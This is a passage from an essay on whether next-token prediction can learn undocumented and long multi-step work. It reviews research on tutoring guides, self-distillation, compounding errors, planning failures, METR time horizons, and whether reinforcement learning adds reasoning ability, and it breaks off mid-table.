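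In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model can find skill that experts struggle to describe. They used excerpts from 700 online maths lessons for children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. In one, the pupil says that Mike has 10 cookies left after starting with 4 and eating 3. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

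The researchers put 320 of these conversations into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write down the steps that expert teachers follow. For comparison, they used an earlier framework that other researchers had built by interviewing four expert tutors. They also asked GPT-4o for a list of steps without showing it any conversations.

They then tested the guides on 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths, including a group that got no guide. Each person replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

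| Guide given to the novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| The framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from 320 conversations, three steps only | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from 320 conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices with any other guide. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the same guide again did better than the framework from the interviews. The conversations therefore contained something useful that was missing from the interviews.

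Their contents were fairly ordinary. The clearest advantage was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness between the two guides wasn't statistically significant. The guide from the conversations told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The interview framework listed encouragement as one of ten or so options, which isn't very practical for a beginner. Part of the result may therefore come from a better-written guide.

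Two further comparisons support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's steps did about as well as the experts' framework even when GPT-4o had seen no conversations. When it wrote replies using general tips from university websites, their overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of replies written with the guide from the conversations, although they were less useful. The scoring is also a weakness, since nobody measured whether any pupil learned. Eight people with tutoring experience scored a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (correlation 0.71).

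The study is still decent evidence that records can reveal habits that experts don't mention. But a beginner could follow the result from a written list, so the skill could be put into words, unlike balancing on scaffolding. Cho and colleagues say their result may not hold in fields such as sales and negotiation, because expert behaviour there is less structured or harder to observe.

### Learning from the work itself

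A purchased demonstration or a log starts to go out of date as soon as it is made. A model that learned while it worked wouldn't have this problem. Dwarkesh Patel argues that laboratories waste their best source of data. By his estimate, 30–50% of a laboratory's computation goes to running models for users, and this computation currently does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet a model in use encounters customers' actual problems and makes mistakes that matter.

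In-context learning already lets a model learn during a session, but keeping everything in the context takes too much memory. Patel's example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which stores about 320 kilobytes per token of context. At that rate, a record of ten million tokens would take 3.2 terabytes, and the record would keep growing. So he thinks the model has to store what it learns in its weights.

The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on a transcript of the session. This rewards it for reproducing everything that happened, including the small talk and the wrong turns, although an account manager doesn't get better by memorising the day's emails. On-policy self-distillation is a proposal for transferring only what was useful. It uses two copies of the same model:

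1. The model works with a customer for a long session, and its context fills up with what it has seen and tried.
2. One copy, the teacher, keeps that context. The other, the student, doesn't have it.
3. The student attempts a task from the session and writes its own answer. "On-policy" refers to this use of the student's own text.
4. At each token of the answer, a program compares the probabilities the student gave with those the teacher would give at the same point.
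5. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If x is the task, y the student's answer and c the context from the session, one way to write the loss is

L = Σ D( P(· | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) ‖ P(· | c, x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) ), summed over t,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the session revealed that hospitals ordering more than ten scanners get 12% off. At the point where the discount belongs, the teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence at that point is about 2.5 bits. At the words of greeting, the two copies agree and the divergence is close to zero. Training therefore concentrates on the discount and mostly leaves the rest alone.

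The method needs no automatic check of the final result, and it gives the student something to learn at every token. One weakness is that if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of the answer follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onward.

Whether this counts as prediction alone is debatable. The loss compares probabilities for the next token and uses no reward, but the target is the teacher's prediction rather than recorded text. Self-distillation also wouldn't correct the teacher's mistakes. If the model wrongly concluded that every hospital gets 12% off, training would copy that error into its weights. Patel imagines users giving each week's work a thumbs up or down, with the model updated only after a thumbs up. This adds a judgment of success that the prediction loss doesn't contain.

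The larger obstacle is the amount of data needed. A model can pick up a fact from one mention in its context, but changing the weights usually takes far more examples. Patel points out that products that learn from use have so far had to learn the same thing from a great many users. His example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to code. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them train it to predict the same thing, which edits programmers accept. An account manager who sends 1,000 quotes a year would need 400,000 years to produce as many examples as Cursor Tab gets in a day.

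Pooling data from many users can teach a model the skills they share, but not how one manufacturer's warehouse and sales team work together, because other firms' data are about other warehouses. A model may learn more from each session through self-distillation than through ordinary fine-tuning, but Patel presents this as a promising idea and doesn't claim that it already works at the scale of a single job.

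### Why useful records stay scarce

Pooling also requires firms to share their data, and many have good reasons not to. If a laboratory trains a model on the manufacturer's sales calls, the manufacturer's competitors can buy that model. In a comment on the blog willdepue, one reader expects most large firms with valuable data to insist that AI companies retain none of it. The reader proposes models that learn inside the customer's own systems and pass nothing back. This would protect the firm, but the model would have only one firm's data to learn from, which is the shortage Patel describes.

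Individuals and small firms have less bargaining power. Oderinwale recounts in *Automation's appetite for human traces* that Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on conversations unless users opted out. Granola, a meeting notes app, trains its own models on users' data by default. Some sales calls are probably already in somebody's training data, but negotiations worth tens of millions of dollars are likely to be the last to be included.

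Even a complete log of actions leaves out the reasons for them. Oderinwale describes a program that tracks new apartment listings and suddenly returns nothing, without an error message. The code is fine, but the website has blocked the program for making too many requests. An experienced engineer works this out and adds a pause between requests. The log records only the pause. A model might infer the reason for it from hundreds of similar episodes, but not from two or three. Asking the engineer afterwards helps only partly, because people's accounts of their own judgment are incomplete reconstructions.

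Failures are especially rare in records. *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, gives the example of making carbon nanotubes. A published recipe may say to heat the ingredients to 800°C with a nickel catalyst. It doesn't say that the reactor takes three hours to reach an even temperature, that residue from the previous run affects the yield, or how to tell which problem spoiled a batch. The institute proposes spending $2 billion over eight years on laboratories that would record their work, including failed experiments, in everything from body-camera video to keystrokes.

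A record of only successes can mislead. Suppose the manufacturer keeps only signed quotes, and 80 out of 100 include free installation. A model trained on them will usually offer it. If the firm had also kept 100 rejected quotes, and 90 of those included free installation, the full record would show that buyers accepted 47% of quotes with the offer and 67% of quotes without it. As with the discounts, this wouldn't prove that the offer was a mistake, but it would show that the firm can't assume the offer helps.

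Some results also arrive too late to be much use. Patel mentions building a company and winning an election, which can take years and which nobody can repeat a thousand times with small changes to see what worked. The manufacturer has a milder version of the problem. If it has 200 accounts on five-year contracts, it learns the outcome of about 40 a year, and each outcome reflects decisions made when prices and competitors were different. As with the notes on hiring decisions, a model can imitate the managers long before anyone knows which of them did well.

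### If only the loss is fixed

If "alone" restricts the training loss but not the data, premise 2 no longer holds for undocumented tasks in general, because much of what these tasks lack is a record, and somebody can often make one. The remaining questions are which records people will find worth making and whom they will allow to use them.

Whether a firm can record enough work to train a model depends heavily on the firm's size. Suppose a model needs 10,000 recorded negotiations to learn to judge buyers, and each costs $20 to record and prepare. A manufacturer with a hundred account managers might be happy to pay the $200,000. A firm whose three managers conduct a total of 150 negotiations a year would need about 67 years to collect the data. It would have to pool its records with other firms, buy a model from someone who had done so, or put its few cases into a prompt and hope that in-context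 learning was enough.

The sceptic's case is therefore weak for skills that many firms need and can observe on a screen or a call, but it remains strong for work that is rare, private or slow to show results, and for anything nobody has done before. Such work may account for a small share of today's wages, but it could become a bottleneck once AI has taken over the rest.

DePue, whose post prompted the comments, claims that the speed of automation depends directly on how fast people can collect data about the economy. This is probably too strong, since a model can learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But it describes the difficulty better than premise 2 does, because it implies that a lack of records limits how quickly prediction can spread through the economy, while leaving open how far prediction can eventually go.

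## Complex tasks and errors over many steps

Even if the manufacturer had recorded everything its account managers did for five years, a model trained on those records might still fail to run an account, because the work takes hundreds of steps and a mistake in March can spoil the renewal in November. The difficulty is the task's complexity, which can take several forms.

A task may be complex because it has many steps. Preparing 200 routine quotes takes many steps, but an error in one quote doesn't affect the others. The steps may also depend on one another. A three-year contract might involve only five decisions, but a generous discount in the first year limits every later price. Finally, the goal may be unclear or the surroundings messy. "Keep this hospital happy" doesn't define success, and the hospital may reorganise its purchasing department halfway through the year. Researchers have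 studied long chains of dependent steps with some precision, but they know much less about unclear goals.

### How small errors add up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, is the person most associated with the argument that small errors doom long outputs. If a model makes an error at each step with probability e, and any error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability

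P = (1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes that this calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never corrects itself.

The argument also predicts too many failures if each token counts as a step. A one-page letter has perhaps 500 tokens, so with a 1% error rate per token, fewer than one letter in a hundred would come out right. Models regularly write sound letters, so either their error rate per token is far below 1% or most unexpected tokens do no damage. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a formal version of the argument that assumes a single correct response, but a letter to a hospital can open in a dozen acceptable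 ways. It makes more sense to count only decisions that can be right or wrong, such as which price to quote.

People who do long tasks well also make mistakes, but they notice and repair most of them. If a share r of errors gets repaired before doing harm, the formula becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

The table shows what this does to an error rate of 1%.

| Steps | No repairs | Nine in ten repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
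|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

How many errors a system can repair depends on the work. A simple program will catch a price quote whose lines don't add up. An account manager who promises the wrong delivery date can send an apology by email. But a wrong price in a signed contract may stay in force for three years, and the seller may never find out that a remark annoyed a buyer.

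Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program around the model could check each step and go back when it finds a mistake. A firm can add such a program even to a base model, without further training. A model can also learn to correct itself through next-token prediction if its training text contains corrections. Corrections are common in email threads but not in finished reports and contracts.

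The same arithmetic also has an encouraging side. Solving the first formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a given level s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 0.5%, it has the same chance on a task of 138 steps, and at 0.1%, on one of 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% correct per step thus doubles the length of task a model can complete, though the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress appear to slow down while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. Compounding errors make long tasks hard for any particular model, but to show that such tasks are impossible for predictors in general, a sceptic would need a reason why prediction can't push the error rate low enough.

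### A long task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a plan they are given. Their prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word and must look up its number and add it to a running total, which requires no outside knowledge and no decisions. If the first word is "apple" (40) and the second is "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and then 25.

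All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn.

The error rate rose as the conversation went on, so the assumption of a constant rate was too optimistic. The growing length of the prompt caused part of the rise. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they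 also did worse when it contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in its prompt, and they suspect that it comes from next-token prediction. In recorded text, a column of sums that already contains mistakes is more likely to contain another, so a model that predicts such text well will be more likely to make mistakes when it continues that column. Self-conditioning is probably the best evidence that the training method makes long tasks harder. If a model quotes a hospital the wrong discount and the email stays in its prompt, the model becomes more likely to repeat the wrong discount in its next quote.

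Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason in writing before they answer, didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue the preceding text, or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the old turns from the prompt also helped models without thinking mode, which supports the second explanation. A firm could also remove old turns when using a model trained only on prediction. Telling models to check their own answers helped less.

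Another experiment gave each model many words at once and measured the largest number of words whose values it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. When answering directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. Among models that reason first, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. Written reasoning also helped models that had no special training in it, so some of the gain comes from writing out the steps rather than from that training.

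These were the leading models of 2025, and current ones would probably do better. None of the results isolates the effect of next-token prediction, because even the models without thinking mode had some post-training. The task is also artificial, since an office would use a spreadsheet for it. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, but they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which a model shops on a website.

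### A plan that training fails to teach

In the running-total task, the models had a correct plan but made mistakes while following it. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a worse failure, in which a model never learns to plan because of the input it receives during training. When a model writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens, but during training it always continues from the correct ones, even after it predicts a wrong one. This practice is called teacher forcing.

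The test is a small route-finding puzzle. Several separate paths, or arms, lead away from a starting point, and only one ends at the goal. For example, suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the two arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The prompt lists the individual links in random order, then gives the start and the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 2, 8.

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. Only one link leads into 8, and it comes from 2. Only one leads into 2, and it comes from 5, so the route must begin with 5. But training goes forwards:

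1. The model has to predict what follows 7. Two links leave 7, so it can choose correctly only by tracing the route back from the goal.
2. Whatever the model predicted, training now supplies the correct 5 and asks what follows. Only one link leaves 5, so the model can find 2 by looking it up, without considering the goal.
3. The same lookup gives 8 after 2.

A model learns the lookup quickly. After that, its loss on the later numbers is almost zero, and it learns nothing more from them. Only the choice after 7 still depends on the goal, which leaves the model very little to learn from. That first choice wouldn't improve at all until the model got every link of the backward trace right, so small changes to its weights don't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

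The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles until the models fitted the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. The models picked the right arm about as often as guessing would, half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. This happened with transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, and with Mamba, a different type. When the researchers put the first number of a randomly chosen arm into the answer, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that models failed even on very small puzzles with two arms.

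A checking program could still correct the model's mistake here by trying each arm in turn, since there are only a few. This becomes impractical when each of several stages has many options.

The more important exception is that the same models learned the puzzle when the training answers ran from the goal back to the start. They were still trained by ordinary next-token prediction, but the reversed order made every number a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also accept earlier proofs that next-token prediction can learn difficult multi-step tasks if the training text includes the intermediate steps. The method fails when the text gives the answer without the working needed to reach it.

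Business documents often state a result before the decisions it depends on. A tender may give its price on page 1 and its delivery plan on page 20, even though the writer settled the plan first. During training, the model always has page 1 available when it predicts page 20, so it can learn to write plans that fit a price without learning to derive a price from a plan. Nobody has shown that this happens with tenders, and a real tender contains many more clues than a list of random numbers. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about stories, where a writer has to know the backstory before writing the conflict, but they don't test it. If they are right, a firm would remove much of the problem by recording its drafts and calculations in the order people made them.

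### Changing what the model predicts

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried to fix the fault by changing the training objective. They hid the correct earlier numbers during training, so the model had to predict the whole route from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models couldn't even fit the training data.

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each point instead of one. DeepSeek used a version of it to train its V3 model. The benefits for ordinary language seem limited. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), predicting two tokens made no difference to the scores of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four lowered them slightly. A related method trains the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming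 Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model trained this way solved a route puzzle with five arms perfectly, while one trained with multi-token prediction failed.

Future-summary prediction adds a single extra training target that summarises what comes next. The simplest summary is the unordered set of upcoming tokens. In the route puzzle, this set contains the numbers on the correct arm, so the model has to identify the arm before it writes the first number. Models trained this way solved the puzzle perfectly. In longer texts, much of this set cannot be predicted from the opening, so a more elaborate version takes its summary from a second model trained to read text backwards. When researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on less distinct text and repeated it to make up the difference, performance fell most with ordinary next-token prediction. Future-summary prediction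 might therefore suit a firm with few records.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which a small extra network predicts the model's next latent state from the current one and the next token. The latent state is the set of internal numbers from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The training pushes the model to keep in its current state the information needed to predict what comes later. Developers can discard the extra network afterwards, so the finished model writes text in the usual way.

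Models trained like this solved close to 100% of route puzzles, including ones with seven arms. The other results varied a lot:

| Test | Next-token prediction | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Combining given numbers to reach a target | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| Completing a taxi route despite random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Average of eight general language tests | 58.8% | 59.2% |

Of these tests, the taxi test most resembles a task that doesn't go to plan. Teoh and colleagues trained models on random routes through Manhattan, and all learned to choose only legal turns. The researchers then replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one 75% of the time. The next-token model still failed to complete 15% of these routes. Multi-token prediction also reached 95%, and it scored 57.3% on the number problems when predicting eight tokens ahead. Most of the improvement on these two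 tests therefore doesn't depend specifically on latent states.

Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) added a coarser prediction several tokens further ahead in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% with next-token prediction, 10.6% with next-latent prediction and 11.3% with the new method. All three models are tiny by current standards and weak at programming, and nobody has published a comparison at the scale of a commercial model.

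The gains are largest on puzzles built to expose the fault and much smaller on general language tests. One likely reason is that models already learn to look ahead to some degree when trained on ordinary text. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) finds that ordinary next-token models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one.

How precisely a model's internal state indicates its final answer in advance depends on the task. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to read a model's final answer from its internal state while it was still reasoning. One of their 12 tasks was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when it became more than 90% accurate. On simpler tasks, probes could roughly predict the answer from the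 start. A person counting digits wouldn't know the answer any earlier either, so this isn't a serious defect. But it suggests that a model managing an account would need to write down its plan and return to it, because the plan is unlikely to exist anywhere else.

The new objectives are not strictly next-token prediction, but they need only recorded text, without rewards or judgments of success. If complex work turned out to require one of them, the sceptic would be right that next-token prediction is not enough, but wrong to extend that conclusion to prediction in general.

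### A proof in favour of next-token prediction

The strongest theoretical result in favor of next-token prediction is in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that minimizing the next-token loss can be enough to make whole passages match the training data, even though the loss scores only one token at a time.

Imagine a checker, a program that reads the opening of a real document and the k tokens that follow, and either flags a fault or doesn't. Those k tokens come from the document itself or from the model. The checker's advantage, α, is how much more often it flags the model's version. If it flags 12% of the model's passages and 2% of the real ones, α is 0.10. The proof then runs as follows:

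1. Suppose that some checker of limited size has an advantage of α.
2. Someone could use it to build a slightly larger model that gives less probability to the passages it flags.
3. The larger model's average loss per token would be lower by at least α²/4k.
4. So if making the model slightly larger can't reduce the minimum loss by that much, no such checker exists.

Nobody has to find the checker or know what kind of fault it would detect. If a developer picks a starting size at random from a suitable range, comparing two model sizes is enough with at least 90% probability. The necessary model size grows only polynomially with k and the size of the checker, and it doesn't depend on document length.

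The condition is also hard to meet. For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.10, α²/4k is 0.000025, or about 0.00004 bits per token. A fault that appears in one passage in ten may therefore barely raise the model's loss, and training has to get extremely close to the minimum loss to remove it.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible network of a given size. Real training adjusts weights a little at a time and isn't guaranteed to find that network. The proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and doesn't establish how much text training would need. The time the model takes to produce output may also grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this growth is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as lists of large numbers and their prime factors, which are easy to check but hard to predict.

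The route puzzle is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to models that have minimized their loss. A model that guesses among five arms hasn't, because its loss on the first choice is about 2.3 bits, and a model that had learned to trace the route backwards would have almost none. Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing the loss would be enough, but Bachmann and Nagarajan show that training can get stuck before it reaches the minimum.

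A model can also match its training data and still fail at a task. If the manufacturer's managers lost 30% of their accounts, a model that matched their records perfectly would lose about 30% too. The theorem is more useful when the records show good work. Suppose 95% of the calculations in the training text are correct and a simple program can check them. If the model is within 5 percentage points of the text, at least 90% of its calculations will be correct.

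Long tasks are also difficult because the guarantee covers only the k tokens after the opening of a real document. After a model has managed an account for months, most of what it reads results from its own earlier decisions. To cover a whole year, k would have to be in the millions, and a running time that grows exponentially with k would be infeasible.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

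The main measure of how long a task current systems can finish comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The puzzles and the proof don't measure this. METR estimates how long each task in its collection takes a skilled person, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and works out how success declines as tasks get longer. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of four hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the system may need only minutes for each.

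The 80% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds four times in five, is shorter than the 50% horizon. If errors occurred at a constant rate, the earlier formula would put it at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. These estimates are rough, although the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results quite well. A 50% success rate might be enough for an account manager who reviews every draft, but a firm that lets the system send binding quotes by itself needs a rate much closer to 99%.

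| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. In the January data, the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

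METR's current tasks can no longer properly measure the best systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. It doesn't seem to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

The tasks are also mostly about software, with clear goals and results that a program can score. The horizons are therefore good evidence of how well models handle long chains of dependent steps, but weak evidence of how well they handle unclear goals and messy conditions. A 16-hour programming task doesn't include a buyer who changes her mind or a colleague who fails to pass on the change. Human working time is also an imperfect measure of complexity, because filling in 200 similar forms can take as long as designing one difficult program.

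METR measures finished agents, which is the main limitation of its results as evidence about prediction alone. Post-training, especially reinforcement learning, may explain much of why recent models have longer horizons. The agents also use software that lets them run programs, read error messages and try again, so they can fix many of their mistakes. The oldest models in the series, such as GPT-2, were trained only on prediction and had horizons of a few seconds, but they were also far smaller than today's. Like the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the trend shows that a system that starts as a text predictor can become much more capable, but it doesn't show how well the latest base models would perform with the same software.

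## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out what pretraining gave

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their products, so outsiders can't test those models on METR's tasks. Researchers have instead compared smaller, public models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They disagree about whether RL creates abilities the base model lacked or mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If it mostly improves reliability, next-token prediction supplied most of the abilities of today's systems.

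### Counting attempts

Most of these comparisons use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
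|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 23% |
| 2% | 18% | 73% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers average pass@k over many problems, so a model that scores higher than another at k = 1 can score lower at k = 256. Suppose a base model solves each of 80 problems in a 100-problem test 2% of the time and never solves the rest. RL raises its success rate to 60% on 60 of those 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. On a single attempt per problem, the RL model scores 36% and the base model 1.6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 80 problems and the RL model 60.

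The measure is less reliable at the extremes. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time, and 256 guesses have a 23% chance of including at least one correct answer. A model that fails all 256 attempts may still have a small chance of solving the problem.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

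*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on maths by RLVR (reinforcement learning with an automatic check). The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths test as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew. On one test, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Programming tests and maths problems with pictures gave similar results, although the starting models in those experiments had already received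 some post-training.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest questions it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one solution had sound reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned the RL model's solutions about the same probability as the solutions it was most likely to write itself, though they checked this on only two problems.

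The way RLVR usually works makes this result unsurprising. The common algorithm, GRPO, learns from differences within a group of attempts:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, say eight.
2. A program marks each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution's advantage is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

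If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will get all eight solutions wrong 85% of the time.

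*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests the same idea on a small scale. After RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. When the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once. They conclude that short RL training mainly teaches a model to use a format that brings out what it can already do. But when they trained for another 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure that ignored formatting, which they interpret as a modest improvement in reasoning.

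### Getting the same results without training

If RL only strengthens a base model's existing tendencies, a better way of sampling from the base model should work as well as RL. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (the fourth in their main experiments) and rescales the results so they sum to one.

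Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, while opening B leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. A temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of each opening to the fourth power, so the weights are 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, and the model picks B about 84% of the time. Power sampling with the same exponent raises the probability of each complete solution instead. The weights are then 0.4⁴ for A and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for B, and the model picks A about 61% of the time because A leads to the most probable solution.

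Nobody can list every possible answer, so a program approximates the method. It writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything from there. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the old and new versions. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but needs no training or answer key.

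| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On maths, the two Qwen models came within about 4 percentage points of their RL-trained versions. RL had made Phi worse at programming, which makes the large win on that model less impressive.

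Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. RL raised the model's single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most probable token. Even on MATH500, it recovered only 18–27% of the gain from RL in three pairs of models, compared with 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Karan and Du's table. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature. In Karan and Du's results, a low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained.

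Zhang and colleagues then compared the two models token by token. They let the base model write the solution, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the RL model's, they used the RL model's token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised the success rate to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

The RL model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The RL model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a simple rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's solutions cut its success rate to 4.5%. Most of the replacements that helped were ordinary changes of wording.

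With more attempts, the advantage of RL disappeared:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
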